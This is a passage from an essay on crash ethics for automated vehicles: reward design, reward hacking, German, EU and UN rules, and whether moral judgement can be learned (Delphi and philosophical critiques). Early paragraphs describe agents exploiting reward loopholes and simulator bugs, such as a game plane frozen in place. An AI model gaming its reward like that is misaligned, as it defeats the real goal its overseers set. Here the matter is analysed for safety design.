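Knox and colleagues also recommend calculating how much crash risk a reward would lead an agent to accept. Li and Okhrin's driving reward gives 25 points for reaching the destination and takes away 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Leaving out the smaller rewards along the way, an agent that stays parked scores 0, so it gains by setting off if

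25 · (1 − p) − 15 · p > 0

where p is the chance of hitting someone. This holds for any p below 62.5%. Li and Okhrin's separate risk limit is there to rule out such bargains, and the agent without any risk cost was indeed the most dangerous in their tests.

A bigger penalty helps, but only up to a point. At 1,000 points, the acceptable risk falls to 2.4% per trip, which is still far too high for a real car. At some much larger penalty, the agent would do best by never driving. Mbrice and colleagues set their optional penalty for steering into a pedestrian at 100 points so that it would exceed any reward the agent could earn. This works as a ban on that act, but it doesn't help the agent choose when every available path would hit somebody.

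Some loopholes are in the simulator instead of the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates the two because designers have to rewrite a faulty reward, but fix a faulty simulator by removing bugs or adding missing constraints. In one of Pan and colleagues' other tests, an aeroplane in a video game was supposed to survive for as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where nothing could hurt it. If a simulated cyclist never reacts to a close pass, a driving agent could similarly learn that squeezing past is safe.

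Designers can look for these failures by measuring the real goal separately from the reward, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises. For a driving agent, they could count injuries to each group of road users, including injuries from crashes between other vehicles. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tested automatic detection on 15,247 training episodes. Their countermeasures reduced reward hacking by up to 54.6% in controlled conditions, though the researchers expect more difficulty in practice.

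Somebody has to think of a harm before anyone can measure it. In Li and Okhrin's training, a collision is one of the events that end a run. The training therefore leaves out the seconds after an impact, and the agent can't learn to stay still when somebody is under the car. If it trained on the Cruise crash, each run would end before the point when the robotaxi drove off.

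## German and international rules on turning accidents into new programming

A developer who learns something from a crash still needs permission to put the lesson into cars on public roads. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by Germany's transport minister the year before, wrote 20 non-binding ethical rules for automated vehicles. Several cover what software may decide in an accident and who should learn from the result. A former constitutional judge chaired the 14-member panel, which included philosophers, a bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of Germany's automobile club and consumer federation.

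### What the German rules let software decide

The Commission mainly wanted cars to avoid dilemmas by driving defensively and, if necessary, operating only in places they can handle. When harm is unavoidable, rule 7 requires software to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to a person. Rule 9, which conflicts with some of the Moral Machine votes, prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental condition. It also prohibits "offsetting" victims, which means sacrificing one person to save several.

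Yet rule 9 says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, which looks like a form of offsetting. The Ethics Commission distinguishes the two by whether anybody knows who the victims will be. In 2006, Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that would have let the military shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state would have been using identifiable, innocent passengers as a means of saving others. A programmer doesn't know who will be in the road. If the software lowers the risk to everyone, it was in each person's interest beforehand, including the person the car eventually hits. The Commission compares this to vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

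The argument works only if the software lowers everyone's risk "in equal measure". In this invented example, there are as many pedestrians as passengers, and the figures are deaths per billion kilometres.

| Software | Pedestrians | Passengers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Update A | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Update B | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Update B saves the most lives but leaves pedestrians worse off than they would have been without it. Only update A, which halves the risk to both groups, meets the Commission's condition. Crash records from a large enough fleet show who bears the risk, so they can reveal that an update has broken the condition, but people had to choose the condition first.

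The Commission could not agree on the case closest to a trolley problem, in which several people are already in immediate danger and the car can save only some of them. It thought minimizing deaths seemed reasonable in that case, but recommended further study.

### Why a court's verdict is a poor instruction

In rule 8, the Ethics Commission argues that decisions between one life and another depend too much on the situation to be programmed in a way that is beyond ethical question. It draws on German law, under which a human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may find the driver not culpable given the emergency. The Commission says that such judgements, made afterwards and in view of special circumstances, cannot readily become general rules for software.

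A good argument against training software on court verdicts is that they concern the drivers' state of mind. Suppose 100 drivers face the same emergency. Sixty swerve and kill someone on the pavement, while 40 stay in their lane and kill two people there. Courts excuse all 100 because none of them had time to think. A developer who trained software on these verdicts would find both manoeuvres marked "excused" and would learn nothing about which was better. A company that chose in advance to kill the person on the pavement could not use the same excuse.

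But the argument doesn't show that developers should leave such cases out of the software. Without a specific rule, the car's ordinary software will still do something, perhaps brake in its lane, and that response is just as general as a written rule.

The Commission also accepted an imperfect general rule when it adopted rule 7, which puts people before property. It knew the rule could have bad results, for example if a car hit a road tanker and caused an oil spill, or brought down a city's power grid. It accepted that risk because nobody could yet build a perfect rule, and a workable one would reduce harm in most cases. The same reasoning would support an imperfect rule about risks to different people.

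Better crash data could answer the Commission's worry that emergencies are too unpredictable to program, so the Commission needs its other argument, which is about autonomy and dignity. The Commission imagines a car on a hillside road that detects children playing ahead. A human driver could choose to go over the cliff or to risk the children's lives. In an automated car, a programmer would make that choice for the person inside, even if it were the choice most people approve of. The Commission finds this hard to reconcile with treating people as self-determining. However, human driving preserves only the driver's choice, since the children have none in either case. More data could not answer the objection that a programmer has no right to make the choice.

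### Planning in advance and revising the plan

*The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) also separates a driver's emergency choice from a programmer's decision, but draws a different conclusion. In its example, a truck suddenly heads for a self-driving car with five passengers. The car can save them only by swerving onto the pavement, where it will probably kill an elderly pedestrian. A driver reacts alone, but the people who plan the car's response can include engineers, lawyers, ethicists and ordinary citizens, who can consider anything they think relevant and negotiate a solution.

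Planning for accidents and judging drivers afterwards may call for different moral principles. Minimising the expected number of deaths could be a sensible aim for planners but a poor standard for blaming a driver who reacted badly. The Ethics Commission would accept that difference. But Nyholm and Smids think that failing to program a response means knowingly giving up a responsibility to control what happens in traffic, so they see the difficulty of the choice as a reason to plan more carefully.

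They also mention a point by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller that weakens rule 8 further. Developers can revise accident software over time, whereas philosophers usually present a trolley case as an isolated event. The first version therefore doesn't have to anticipate every circumstance a court might later consider. If reviewers find that the car treated a reckless driver and a careful one alike, the next version can distinguish them where the sensors allow. The Commission seems to have had something similar in mind, since rule 8 ends by recommending an independent public agency to process the lessons of accidents systematically.

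Revision has limits, though. Each new version is another general rule that people choose before the next accident, which will differ from the one that prompted the change. The reviewers also need a standard for deciding that the old version was wrong. If they disagree about whether passengers or pedestrians should bear more risk, reviewing more accidents will not settle the disagreement.

### One accident and six decisions

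Rules 8, 11 and 18 imply a process for turning an accident into new programming. Rule 11 requires manufacturers to keep monitoring and improving vehicles they have already delivered, where possible and reasonable. Rule 18 recommends submitting relevant scenarios to a central catalogue run by a neutral body, which would use them to develop common standards and perhaps acceptance tests.

Suppose a driverless shuttle is travelling through a German town when an e-scooter rider falls in front of it. If it brakes in its lane, it has a 60% chance of seriously injuring the rider. If it also steers onto the edge of the pavement, it will miss the rider but has a 20% chance of seriously injuring a man waiting for a bus. It steers and breaks the man's hip.

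The manufacturer decides what the shuttle records beyond the legal minimum. The record should contain both estimates, 60% and 20%, because reviewers need to know which options the software compared, as in the case of the cyclist's broken leg.

In the Ethics Commission's sketch, vehicle data go first to the manufacturer, which then forwards "identified errors" to the catalogue. One suggestion was to collect situations in which the car misread its surroundings and the automated mode switched off. The shuttle read its surroundings correctly and carried out the manoeuvre its designers intended, so its manufacturer could honestly report no error. A catalogue of errors would therefore collect factual lessons but miss the accidents that raise questions about values. A manufacturer might also leave out something embarrassing, as Cruise did in its first reports.

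The public agency's experts decide whether the shuttle should have steered. If they want the fewest injuries, it was right to steer, because a 20% risk is lower than a 60% risk. But rule 9 also forbids people who take part in creating a traffic risk to sacrifice those who did not. The man at the bus stop had no part in it, while the rider and the shuttle's operator did, so by this rule the shuttle should have braked in its lane. The experts would have to decide whether exposing a man to a 20% risk counts as sacrificing him. Nyholm and Smids suggest that many people who would reject certain death for a pedestrian would accept a 1% chance of it to save five passengers. People stop accepting the risk somewhere between 1% and 100%, but the experts can't learn where from this accident. Outcome bias may also affect their judgement, because they know about the broken hip.

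The neutral body turns the accident into a new simulated test and decides what counts as passing. If the test requires the shuttle to stay off the pavement, the body has put the experts' moral judgement into a technical specification, where later engineers may not recognise it as a moral judgement. The test also needs variations. If every version has a person standing on the pavement, a manufacturer could pass by training its vehicles never to use the pavement, and they would then hit fallen riders even when it was empty.

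Before approving the changed software, the licensing authority decides whether it is safe enough as a whole. In 1,000 emergencies exactly like this one, the old software would injure about 200 bystanders, and the new software would injure about 600 riders. Protecting uninvolved people may justify 400 additional injuries, but the authority should know that it is accepting them, and it will not know if it checks only whether the shuttle passes the new test.

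The manufacturer installs the approved version across its fleet. Some vehicles may miss it, so the Commission suggested a safety check that would make an automated function unavailable until the car had installed any critical update. Other companies' vehicles would keep their old behaviour unless the new test applied to them too. The main advantage of a shared catalogue is that one company's accident could lead to changes in its competitors' cars. Zoox had to discover for itself in 2025 that its software could lose track of a person on the ground, more than a year after Cruise's findings became public.

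### The European experts' recommendations

Three years after the German rules, 14 experts advised the European Commission on the same questions. Santoni de Sio (2021), the group's rapporteur, explains in *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles* that its members spoke for themselves and not for the Commission. He also describes a wider move in the field, which the group's report reflects, away from trolley cases and towards everyday risk, responsibility and justice.

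In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) treat a dilemma as the extreme end of ordinary risk management. They doubt that anyone could identify the exact moment when ordinary risk management becomes a dilemma, so they don't specify whom a car should hit. A car's behaviour in a dilemma is acceptable by default if it distributed risk properly throughout the sequence leading to the crash, followed the report's other principles, and could not reasonably have avoided the situation earlier. For the shuttle, reviewers would look at its speed near the bus stop and its distance from the scooter before considering the final swerve.

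Accident statistics partly determine what counts as distributing risk properly. The experts propose comparing each group's share of the harm with its share of the time people spend on the road. If cyclists account for 5% of that time and 15% of the deaths, their ratio is 3. Policymakers could then require cars to slow down near cyclists or give them more room until the ratio falls, as long as no other group suffers more total harm than it does now. The experts say this corrects an inequality and does not value cyclists' safety above other people's.

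This comes closer than anything in the German rules to letting outcomes change a car's priorities. As more cyclists die, the case for protecting them grows stronger. But the statistics have this effect only because the experts had already decided that the ratios should be more equal. Someone who cared only about total deaths could use the same figures to direct effort wherever it would save the most lives.

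The two sets of recommendations can also conflict. An update that lowered cyclists' risk by 40% and passengers' risk by 5% would satisfy the European experts, since nobody is worse off and the most vulnerable group gains the most. But the German condition that everyone's risk must fall equally would rule it out, at least if taken literally.

Bonnefon and colleagues recommend recording and reviewing the outcomes of dilemmas and other dangerous situations, including those recognised only later, and using them to update the software. This would cover the shuttle even though it made no technical error. They encourage manufacturers to share data with safety agencies and suggest aviation as a model. To protect privacy or trade secrets, a company might sometimes share information extracted from the data instead of the recordings. That would make it harder for an agency to notice something the company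 had overlooked.

They also want every new model and every update to be at least as safe for each category of road user as a benchmark based on conventional driving, even if the fleet is safe on average. This standard is demanding because, they warn, conclusive statistics on deaths and injuries could take decades to collect. Until then, an authority would have to rely on near-collisions, simulation and tests of single functions, such as recognising traffic lights.

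The European experts give a bigger role to judging decisions afterwards than rule 8 does. One of their options is to let a car break a traffic rule when doing so would be safer, provided that the car can explain the decision afterwards. The courts would then decide whether it was justified. A series of such rulings would be more useful to developers than verdicts on panicking drivers, because the courts would be judging the manoeuvre and the reasons for it. However, the experts also ask researchers to study whether a machine can reasonably balance one norm against another in this way.

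### The law in 2026

Germany's autonomous driving act, in force since July 2021, made some of the ethical rules binding. A driverless vehicle's accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority. If the vehicle cannot avoid endangering one person or another, the system must not weigh them by personal characteristics. The act does not specify whether the system may take into account how many people are at risk. It requires the vehicle's keeper to store data on events such as accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves, and the Federal Motor Transport Authority can demand these data. The same authority grants the operating permits, so an accident may cast doubt on its decision to approve the vehicle. The Ethics Commission had wanted an independent agency to process the lessons from accidents.

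Under Europe's type approval system, an authority must approve a vehicle design before the manufacturer can sell it, whereas the American recall process corrects defects afterwards. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), still in force in amended form in 2026, applies to driverless vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes and in automated parking. It distinguishes in-service monitoring, the safety evidence a manufacturer gathers on the road, from in-service reporting, the data it passes on to show how safe the system is. Authorities may therefore see only part of what the manufacturer knows. The regulation also provides for an identification number for the approved software, which helps investigators establish which version was driving.

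The European Commission defines "unreasonable risk" as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a human-driven vehicle would pose in comparable situations. This definition alone would not rule out an update that moved risk from passengers to pedestrians while the total stayed the same. Preventing that would require a separate rule about how risk is shared.

The United Nations rules are at an earlier stage. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Secretary-General received the text, Regulation No. 185, on 28 July, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026). Despite the vote, the regulation counts as adopted only if too few countries object to block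 it within six months of the notice, so it can't bind anybody before 2027. A parallel global technical regulation is meant for countries outside the European approval system, such as the United States.

Both UN texts rely on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. According to a March report to the forum, summarised by the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts depend more on this argument, the company's safety management and reports from the road than on strict tests with pass marks. Auditors must check the safety management, and UN News adds that simulators and other virtual test tools must meet credibility criteria. This differs from the German idea of a central catalogue with common acceptance tests. If the shuttle's manufacturer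 had to revise its safety case after the accident, the company would be the first to argue what the accident meant, and the authority would respond.

In April 2026, the European Commission proposed a revised explanation of how incident reports lead to analysis, updates and continuous improvement. The proposal removed the word "expected" to avoid implying an obligation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A duty to report an accident is easier to enforce than a duty to learn from it, because an authority can check whether a report arrived but may not be able to prove that the company should have changed its software.

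A May 2026 proposal for the global technical regulation specified storing images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The later seconds can be crucial, because a recording that ended at the impact would have left out the Cruise robotaxi driving off. But images alone would not contain the shuttle's two risk estimates.

### Whether a car may change its own crash behaviour

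As of 2026, regulators do not allow a car to rewrite its own crash behaviour while in service. According to GlobalAutoRegs, regulated safety systems do not train themselves on the road. Retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer must validate and assess again before releasing it as a controlled update under UN Regulation 156, which covers vehicle software updates. A UN working group is still preparing a reference document on artificial intelligence in vehicles, which GlobalAutoRegs lists for submission in June 2027.

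The German rules are slightly more open. The Ethics Commission distinguished learning systems, which developers train before release, from self-learning systems, which continue to improve during operation. Rule 18 permits self-learning if it makes driving safer, meets the safety requirements for vehicle control and does not undermine the other rules. In 2017, the Commission thought the technology could not yet meet these conditions and recommended keeping self-learning out of safety-critical functions until there was enough certainty that it could.

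One reason is that self-learning cars would become different from each other. If 1,000 shuttles each learned from their own streets, there would soon be 1,000 versions of the software, and testing one would provide little information about the rest. Nyholm and Smids similarly object to letting owners choose their car's accident settings, because different settings would make coordination between cars harder and the cars less safe.

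Central approval causes delay, and even Cruise's own correction took about a month. But a self-learning car would not necessarily do better. The shuttle that broke the man's hip would have only one injury to learn from, and if it immediately learned never to steer onto a pavement, it would be reacting largely to bad luck. Operators can deal with the delay more safely by restricting or withdrawing the fleet until the new version is ready.

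Keeping safety functions separate from other functions can also be difficult. The Commission thought a car might be allowed to learn its driver's personal style. Suppose a car learns that its driver likes to follow closely, and shortens its gap from two seconds to one. At 50 km/h, it now has about 14 metres less in which to react when the vehicle ahead stops. Its emergency software is unchanged, but it will face more emergencies and have fewer ways to avoid a crash. To keep crash behaviour within the approved limits, an authority would also have to set a minimum following distance that the car could not learn to reduce.

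## Whether moral knowledge can be learned from examples and outcomes

Regulators in 2026 let people decide how a crash should change the next version of the software. This may be a temporary precaution, or some part of that decision may always be beyond machines. Philosophers and computer scientists have given four main arguments for the second view: outcomes don't determine what is good, there is no agreed set of right answers, morality can't be reduced to rules, and a machine can neither act for the right reasons nor answer for what it does.

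How much these arguments prove depends on what "moral knowledge" means. When the car meets a cyclist beside a parked van, its software might predict that most people would want it to brake, make the car brake here and in other cases where it should, or know why braking is right, for instance because the cyclist is unprotected. It is possible to have one of these abilities without the others. A lawyer can predict a jury's verdict while thinking it wrong, and a guide dog stops at the kerb without knowing anything about ethics.

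### How well Delphi predicts moral judgements

The Allen Institute for AI put a system called Delphi online in October 2021 to test the first ability. A user types in an act, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and Delphi returns a short verdict, in this case "It's bad". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Many of the situations came from Reddit, including a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The judgements came from paid online workers, most of them white, educated Americans.

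Delphi learned the way the Stony Brook reward model did, by adjusting itself whenever it gave a person's answer a low probability. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi's verdicts matched the workers' on 92.8% of situations it had not seen. General-purpose language models scored between 60.2% and 79.5% without examples to follow, but those models are old and newer ones may do much better.

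Delphi needed surprisingly little data to reach most of its final accuracy. With 0.1% of the training examples, roughly 1,400, it reached 86.9%. Using all of them raised its accuracy to 93.2% on the same measure, roughly halving the errors.

Delphi's verdicts also varied with context. Its verdict was "It's wrong" for killing a bear, "It's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "It's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. The researchers wrote 259 new situations of this kind, some simple and some with added details. The details always shifted Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's, but the size of the shift matched in only 74.5% of cases.

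Other changes of wording exposed mistakes that few people would make. Delphi judged "becoming a robot" bad but "becoming a cyborg" acceptable, according to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* found that it approved of spending either $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that it had trouble with unlawful acts, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry. A car would be dangerous if it treated hurry as an excuse or a thousandfold difference in a number as unimportant.

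Jiang and colleagues systematically tested how one kind of rewording affected Delphi's answers. They combined 213 descriptions of people with 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to produce 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted any disagreement from Delphi as an error, then repeated the test with "should have" in place of "have". They also trained an improved version, Delphi+, on questions from the public website that Delphi had got wrong, after paid workers had judged them.

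| Version | Errors with "have the right" | Errors with "should have the right" |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Delphi+ | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The errors mostly concerned people who are poor, homeless, or from countries in conflict. The researchers think the first wording reflects the world as it is and the second the world as it should be. Delphi may have learned from its training text that homeless people often cannot exercise their rights. If so, its answers were partly accurate as descriptions but morally wrong.

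The 92.8% is also a narrower achievement than it sounds, because the unseen situations came from the same collection as the training examples and so resembled them. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) argues that nobody knows what a representative sample of all moral situations would look like. It also notes that some of the judgements are not moral ones. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", which is advice about health.

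### From what happens to what ought to happen

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality kept moving from statements about what *is* to statements about what *ought* to be without explaining the step. For a machine that learns from crashes, his point becomes this argument:

1. A record of outcomes contains only facts about what happened.
2. Facts about what happened do not by themselves imply that anything is good, bad or required.
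3. So a machine cannot learn from outcomes alone which of them are good. It needs an evaluative standard from somewhere else.

The conclusion fits every learning system discussed so far. Li and Okhrin's agent got its standard from a risk formula, and the agents that voted among moral theories got theirs from preset scores.

The same problem arises when a machine is trained on people's judgements, even though those judgements already contain words like "wrong". That 90% of workers called an act wrong is only another fact about what happened. Jiang and colleagues accepted this in 2021. They described their aim as strictly descriptive and left it to others to argue that anybody ought to follow the verdicts of their model, Delphi.

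Talat and colleagues reply that a system built to give moral verdicts can't remain descriptive, since to call an act wrong is to tell people not to do it. The designers could make the output a prediction again by rewording it as "most of our raters would call this wrong". A carmaker doesn't have that option, because using a predicted verdict to decide whether the car swerves turns a survey result into an instruction.

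Human beings face the same gap, yet they seem to learn. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) asks how an artificial system could become sensitive to ethical concerns, meaning that it could reliably detect ethically relevant features and respond to them appropriately. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems*, he says that developers cannot simply give machines "our" values, because people have no single set of values. Developers might instead make it possible for a machine to learn the most justified ones.

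A child also starts with a few moral standards, which come from nature or her parents rather than from outcomes, and changes them as she gains experience and hears arguments. John Rawls, whose work inspired Delphi's design, called the mature form of this process reflective equilibrium. People compare their general principles with their judgements about particular cases, and when the two conflict, they revise whichever they have less reason to trust.

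The shuttle that steered onto the pavement and broke a man's hip shows how outcomes can contribute to moral knowledge. Its designers began with the principle of causing the fewest injuries. If they now judge that the shuttle should not have endangered a bystander, they can either drop that judgement or add an exception to the principle. If they add the exception and then learn that it would triple the number of people injured in such emergencies, they might well reconsider. People often endorse a principle before they know how much harm it would cause, and injury figures give them that information.

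This reply does not close Hume's gap, because every revision relies on some other value that the designers are not currently questioning. It does show that machines are not alone in needing a starting standard. But to learn as people do, a machine would have to treat its own standard as possibly mistaken, and none of these systems did. Delphi+ improved because people recognised some of Delphi's answers as mistakes and collected better ones.

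### No answer key

The next argument concerns testing. Machine-learning researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) criticises the use of moral dilemmas for this purpose:

1. To score a machine's moral answers, researchers need correct answers to compare them with, which they call a ground truth.
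2. Nobody has correct answers to moral dilemmas.
3. So no score on a set of dilemmas can show that a machine has learned what is right.

In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Travis LaCroix calls benchmarks based on moral dilemmas a category mistake, because philosophers design dilemmas to have no right answer. A trolley case can help show which principles a person holds, but only if people are free to answer differently.

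Non-cognitivists hold that moral claims, like questions or exclamations, are neither true nor false. If they are right, no moral question has a ground truth, even outside dilemmas, where the answer may seem obvious.

The Moral Machine showed that votes are a poor source of moral knowledge. Talat and colleagues explain why with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close, and anyone could confirm this by weighing the ox. There is no similar way to check an average of moral opinions, and majorities have been badly wrong before, for example about slavery.

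Yet people agree about a great deal, and their agreement can limit what a machine may do even where it leaves some cases undecided. Suppose a developer needs a weight, w, for a cyclist's injury, with a passenger's injury counting as 1. In this invented survey, practically everyone agrees on two cases. The car should accept a 10% risk of injuring the passenger to avoid a 60% risk of injuring the cyclist. It should not accept a 50% risk to the passenger to avoid a 5% risk to the cyclist. These two verdicts give

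60 · w > 10, so w is more than about 0.17

5 · w < 50, so w is less than 10

The developer can now work out a case that nobody in the survey considered. If staying on course means a 40% risk to the cyclist and swerving means a 2% risk to the passenger, the car should swerve for any w above 0.05. Every weight that fits the agreed cases is above 0.05, so they settle this case too. The case by the parked van is still unresolved, because the corrected figures put the threshold between braking and swerving at 0.5, and the agreed cases allow weights both above and below that.

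One of Delphi's sources used agreement in a similar way, deliberately leaving out divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. That gives a model reliable examples, but a high score on them is no evidence that it can handle hard cases. In a test of 100 crash choices, for example, raters might agree on 80 and split evenly on 20. Suppose two models get the 80 agreed cases right, but in the disputed cases one always favours the passenger and the other always favours the cyclist. Each will match a randomly chosen rater about 90% of the time, even though they would injure different people.

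The argument from ground truth therefore refutes the claim that a good score proves a machine is right about dilemmas. It is much weaker against the claim that a machine can predict moral judgements, because people's answers exist whether or not moral truths do. The agreed cases also rule out some terrible policies for how a machine should behave. But a car cannot decline to decide a disputed case the way a chatbot can decline to answer, so somebody has to choose a weight within the permitted range before the car meets the cyclist.

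Talat and colleagues would still object to building today's agreement into software, because they think ethics develops through debate and dissent. Some views that were once nearly universal later came to seem indefensible, and a model trained on them would have kept applying them. Developers could reduce this danger by publishing the agreed cases and regularly collecting new judgements. They would also have to let the people affected challenge the results, which a survey of raters does not allow.

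### Rules and particular cases

John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy are the philosophers most associated with the idea that morality can't be written down as rules. McDowell argued that however carefully someone formulated a decent person's outlook as principles, applying them mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. Dancy's particularism goes further. *A particularistic moral mind* (Marrone, 2021), which criticises the view, summarises it as the claim that there are no general moral principles and that acting morally does not consist in applying them.

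Dancy's main reason is that the same feature can count differently in different cases. If a pedestrian crossed against the signal, that may be a reason to let him bear more of the risk, but not if he is four years old or ran into the road to rescue a child. Any rule about jaywalkers would need exceptions for these cases, and those exceptions might need further exceptions.

An argument against moral machines follows:

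1. A computer can only apply rules that somebody could have written down in advance.
2. No set of such rules gives the right answer in every moral case.
3. So no computer can replace moral judgement.

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) oppose autonomous weapons because they deny that moral judgement is a procedure a computer could carry out.

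The first premise was more plausible when programmers wrote every rule by hand. The philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network to classify described actions as permissible or impermissible, using examples and no stated moral rules. The network learned to place similar cases close together, so it could classify a new case by where it fell among the old ones. It follows mathematical rules, but nobody could have written them down beforehand as moral principles, which are the kind of rule McDowell and Dancy had in mind.

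Guarini's work doesn't vindicate particularism, though. When he analysed how the network had arranged its cases, he found it useful to describe the arrangement in terms of contributory standards. These are considerations that count for or against an act without deciding the matter alone, such as "it would kill someone". He concluded that particularists may underestimate the importance of some kinds of principle. Another limitation is that the network could predict classifications but could not explain why they were right.

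Delphi's record supports the same conclusion. Its verdicts on the bear show that a network can respond to details without a list of exceptions. But its verdicts on the robot and the cyborg show that it also responds to irrelevant details, and particularism gives no general way to tell relevant details from irrelevant ones. A developer who wants to call it an error to respond to irrelevant details needs at least the principle that morally equivalent cases should get the same verdict.

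In 2025, Jiang and colleagues reintroduced written principles in a hybrid version of Delphi. It breaks a question such as whether to shoot a bear to save your child into parts, "shooting a bear" and "saving your child", and rephrases the whole question in several ways. Delphi judges each part and each rephrasing. Ten written principles, including a rule against killing, supply further judgements. The program then marks every pair of judgements that contradict each other and searches for the most consistent set. If Delphi approves of "mass genocide for the greater good" in one wording and condemns it in another, the program can discard the approval as inconsistent with the rest. People can read the resulting diagram to see which judgements produced the answer, but it doesn't show whether the ten principles are correct.

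The second premise is probably true, but it sets a standard that people do not meet either. A car can behave acceptably without having the right answer in every conceivable case, as long as it is right in common cases, avoids disasters in rare ones, and gives consistent answers when nothing relevant has changed. Goodall combined fixed limits with learning inside them, which was an early version of the same compromise.

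### Right reasons and responsibility

Suppose a machine predicted moral judgements perfectly and behaved perfectly too. Some philosophers would still deny that it acted morally:

1. To act morally, an agent must act for the right reasons and be able to take responsibility for the act.
2. A machine has no reasons of its own and cannot take responsibility.
3. So a machine cannot act morally, however well it behaves.

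Purves and colleagues argue that moral credit depends on the reasons for an action. People do not admire someone who rescues a drowning child only for the reward money, even though the child is just as safe. Likewise, if a car has no concern for a cyclist, it deserves no moral credit for braking to avoid her.

*Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) is mainly about responsibility. Sparrow imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car crash. With further treatment, the father would probably live another ten years in reduced health. Without it, he would die and his organs could save three people. Adam installs an app that very accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it recommends, and sleeps soundly. Sparrow compares him with Brian, who uses an app to work out his mortgage payments.

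Nobody objects to what Brian does, but Sparrow expects most readers to find Adam's conduct shallow. Anyone could do Brian's calculation for him, but the decision about Adam's father is Adam's to make, and he, not the app, will feel remorse if he comes to think it was wrong. Sparrow also thinks the force of moral advice depends on who gives it. People listen to someone who has faced a similar choice and lived with the result, and a machine has no such experience. He therefore concludes that there is "no corpus of ethical truths" on which developers could train an AI.

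Sparrow's conclusion about training data is too strong if it concerns prediction, since Delphi learned to predict many judgements from that kind of data. It is more convincing about the third ability, because an app could say everything a wise adviser would say and Adam would still not know whether it understood what losing a father means.

For a vehicle, however, reliable behaviour may be enough. A car that brakes for a cyclist protects her whether or not it can feel remorse. Sparrow himself accepts that designers can build machines that do better or worse at goals people set. Talat and colleagues, who are among the strongest critics of moral machines, compare safe technology to a seat belt, which protects people without understanding ethics. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that machines with general intelligence would have to make their own moral judgements to be good,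 but a car has a much narrower job.

James Moor's scale of machine morality, which Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses for European law, runs from machines that merely affect people, through "implicit" and "explicit" ethical agents, to full moral agents like adult humans. An implicit agent behaves well because its designers built it that way, while an explicit one reasons about what is ethical. On this scale, a safe car could be an implicit agent without being an explicit one.

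The reply needs qualifying because a machine's reasons can affect its behaviour even if nobody cares about moral credit. Suppose a car learned to stop for school buses only because every bus in its training data was yellow. It would pass every test with yellow buses, then drive past a white one while children were crossing. In a limited sense, the car had been stopping for the wrong reason. Developers can check for this by changing the bus's colour in simulation. They want the car to have roughly Railton's sensitivity, a reliable response to the features that matter, which requires neither empathy nor remorse.

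The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests that military robots should be able to interpret and respond to blame, since they will sometimes make mistakes. A car company already does something similar when it retrains its software after complaints. But correcting a machine's behaviour is different from holding it responsible, and someone injured by the car can reasonably want both.

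Sparrow answers that the designers or users are responsible for whatever the machine does, and that this may be a strong reason not to use one where the moral stakes are high enough. His story about Adam therefore applies to engineers more than to cars. A company's engineers would be doing what Adam did if they bought a trained model of public morality, installed it because of its high accuracy and stopped thinking about the matter.

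Talat and colleagues call such systems "unsafe at any accuracy", partly because crowdsourcing hides who made the decision. The workers who judged examples about phone calls and lawnmowers for Delphi did not know how a model would recombine their answers, and no single worker holds the opinions it produced. A manufacturer that used such a model could claim to be following public opinion. If the man at the bus stop asked why the shuttle had steered towards him, the company could tell him that most raters preferred it. That answer would explain where the rule came from without justifying the risk to him.
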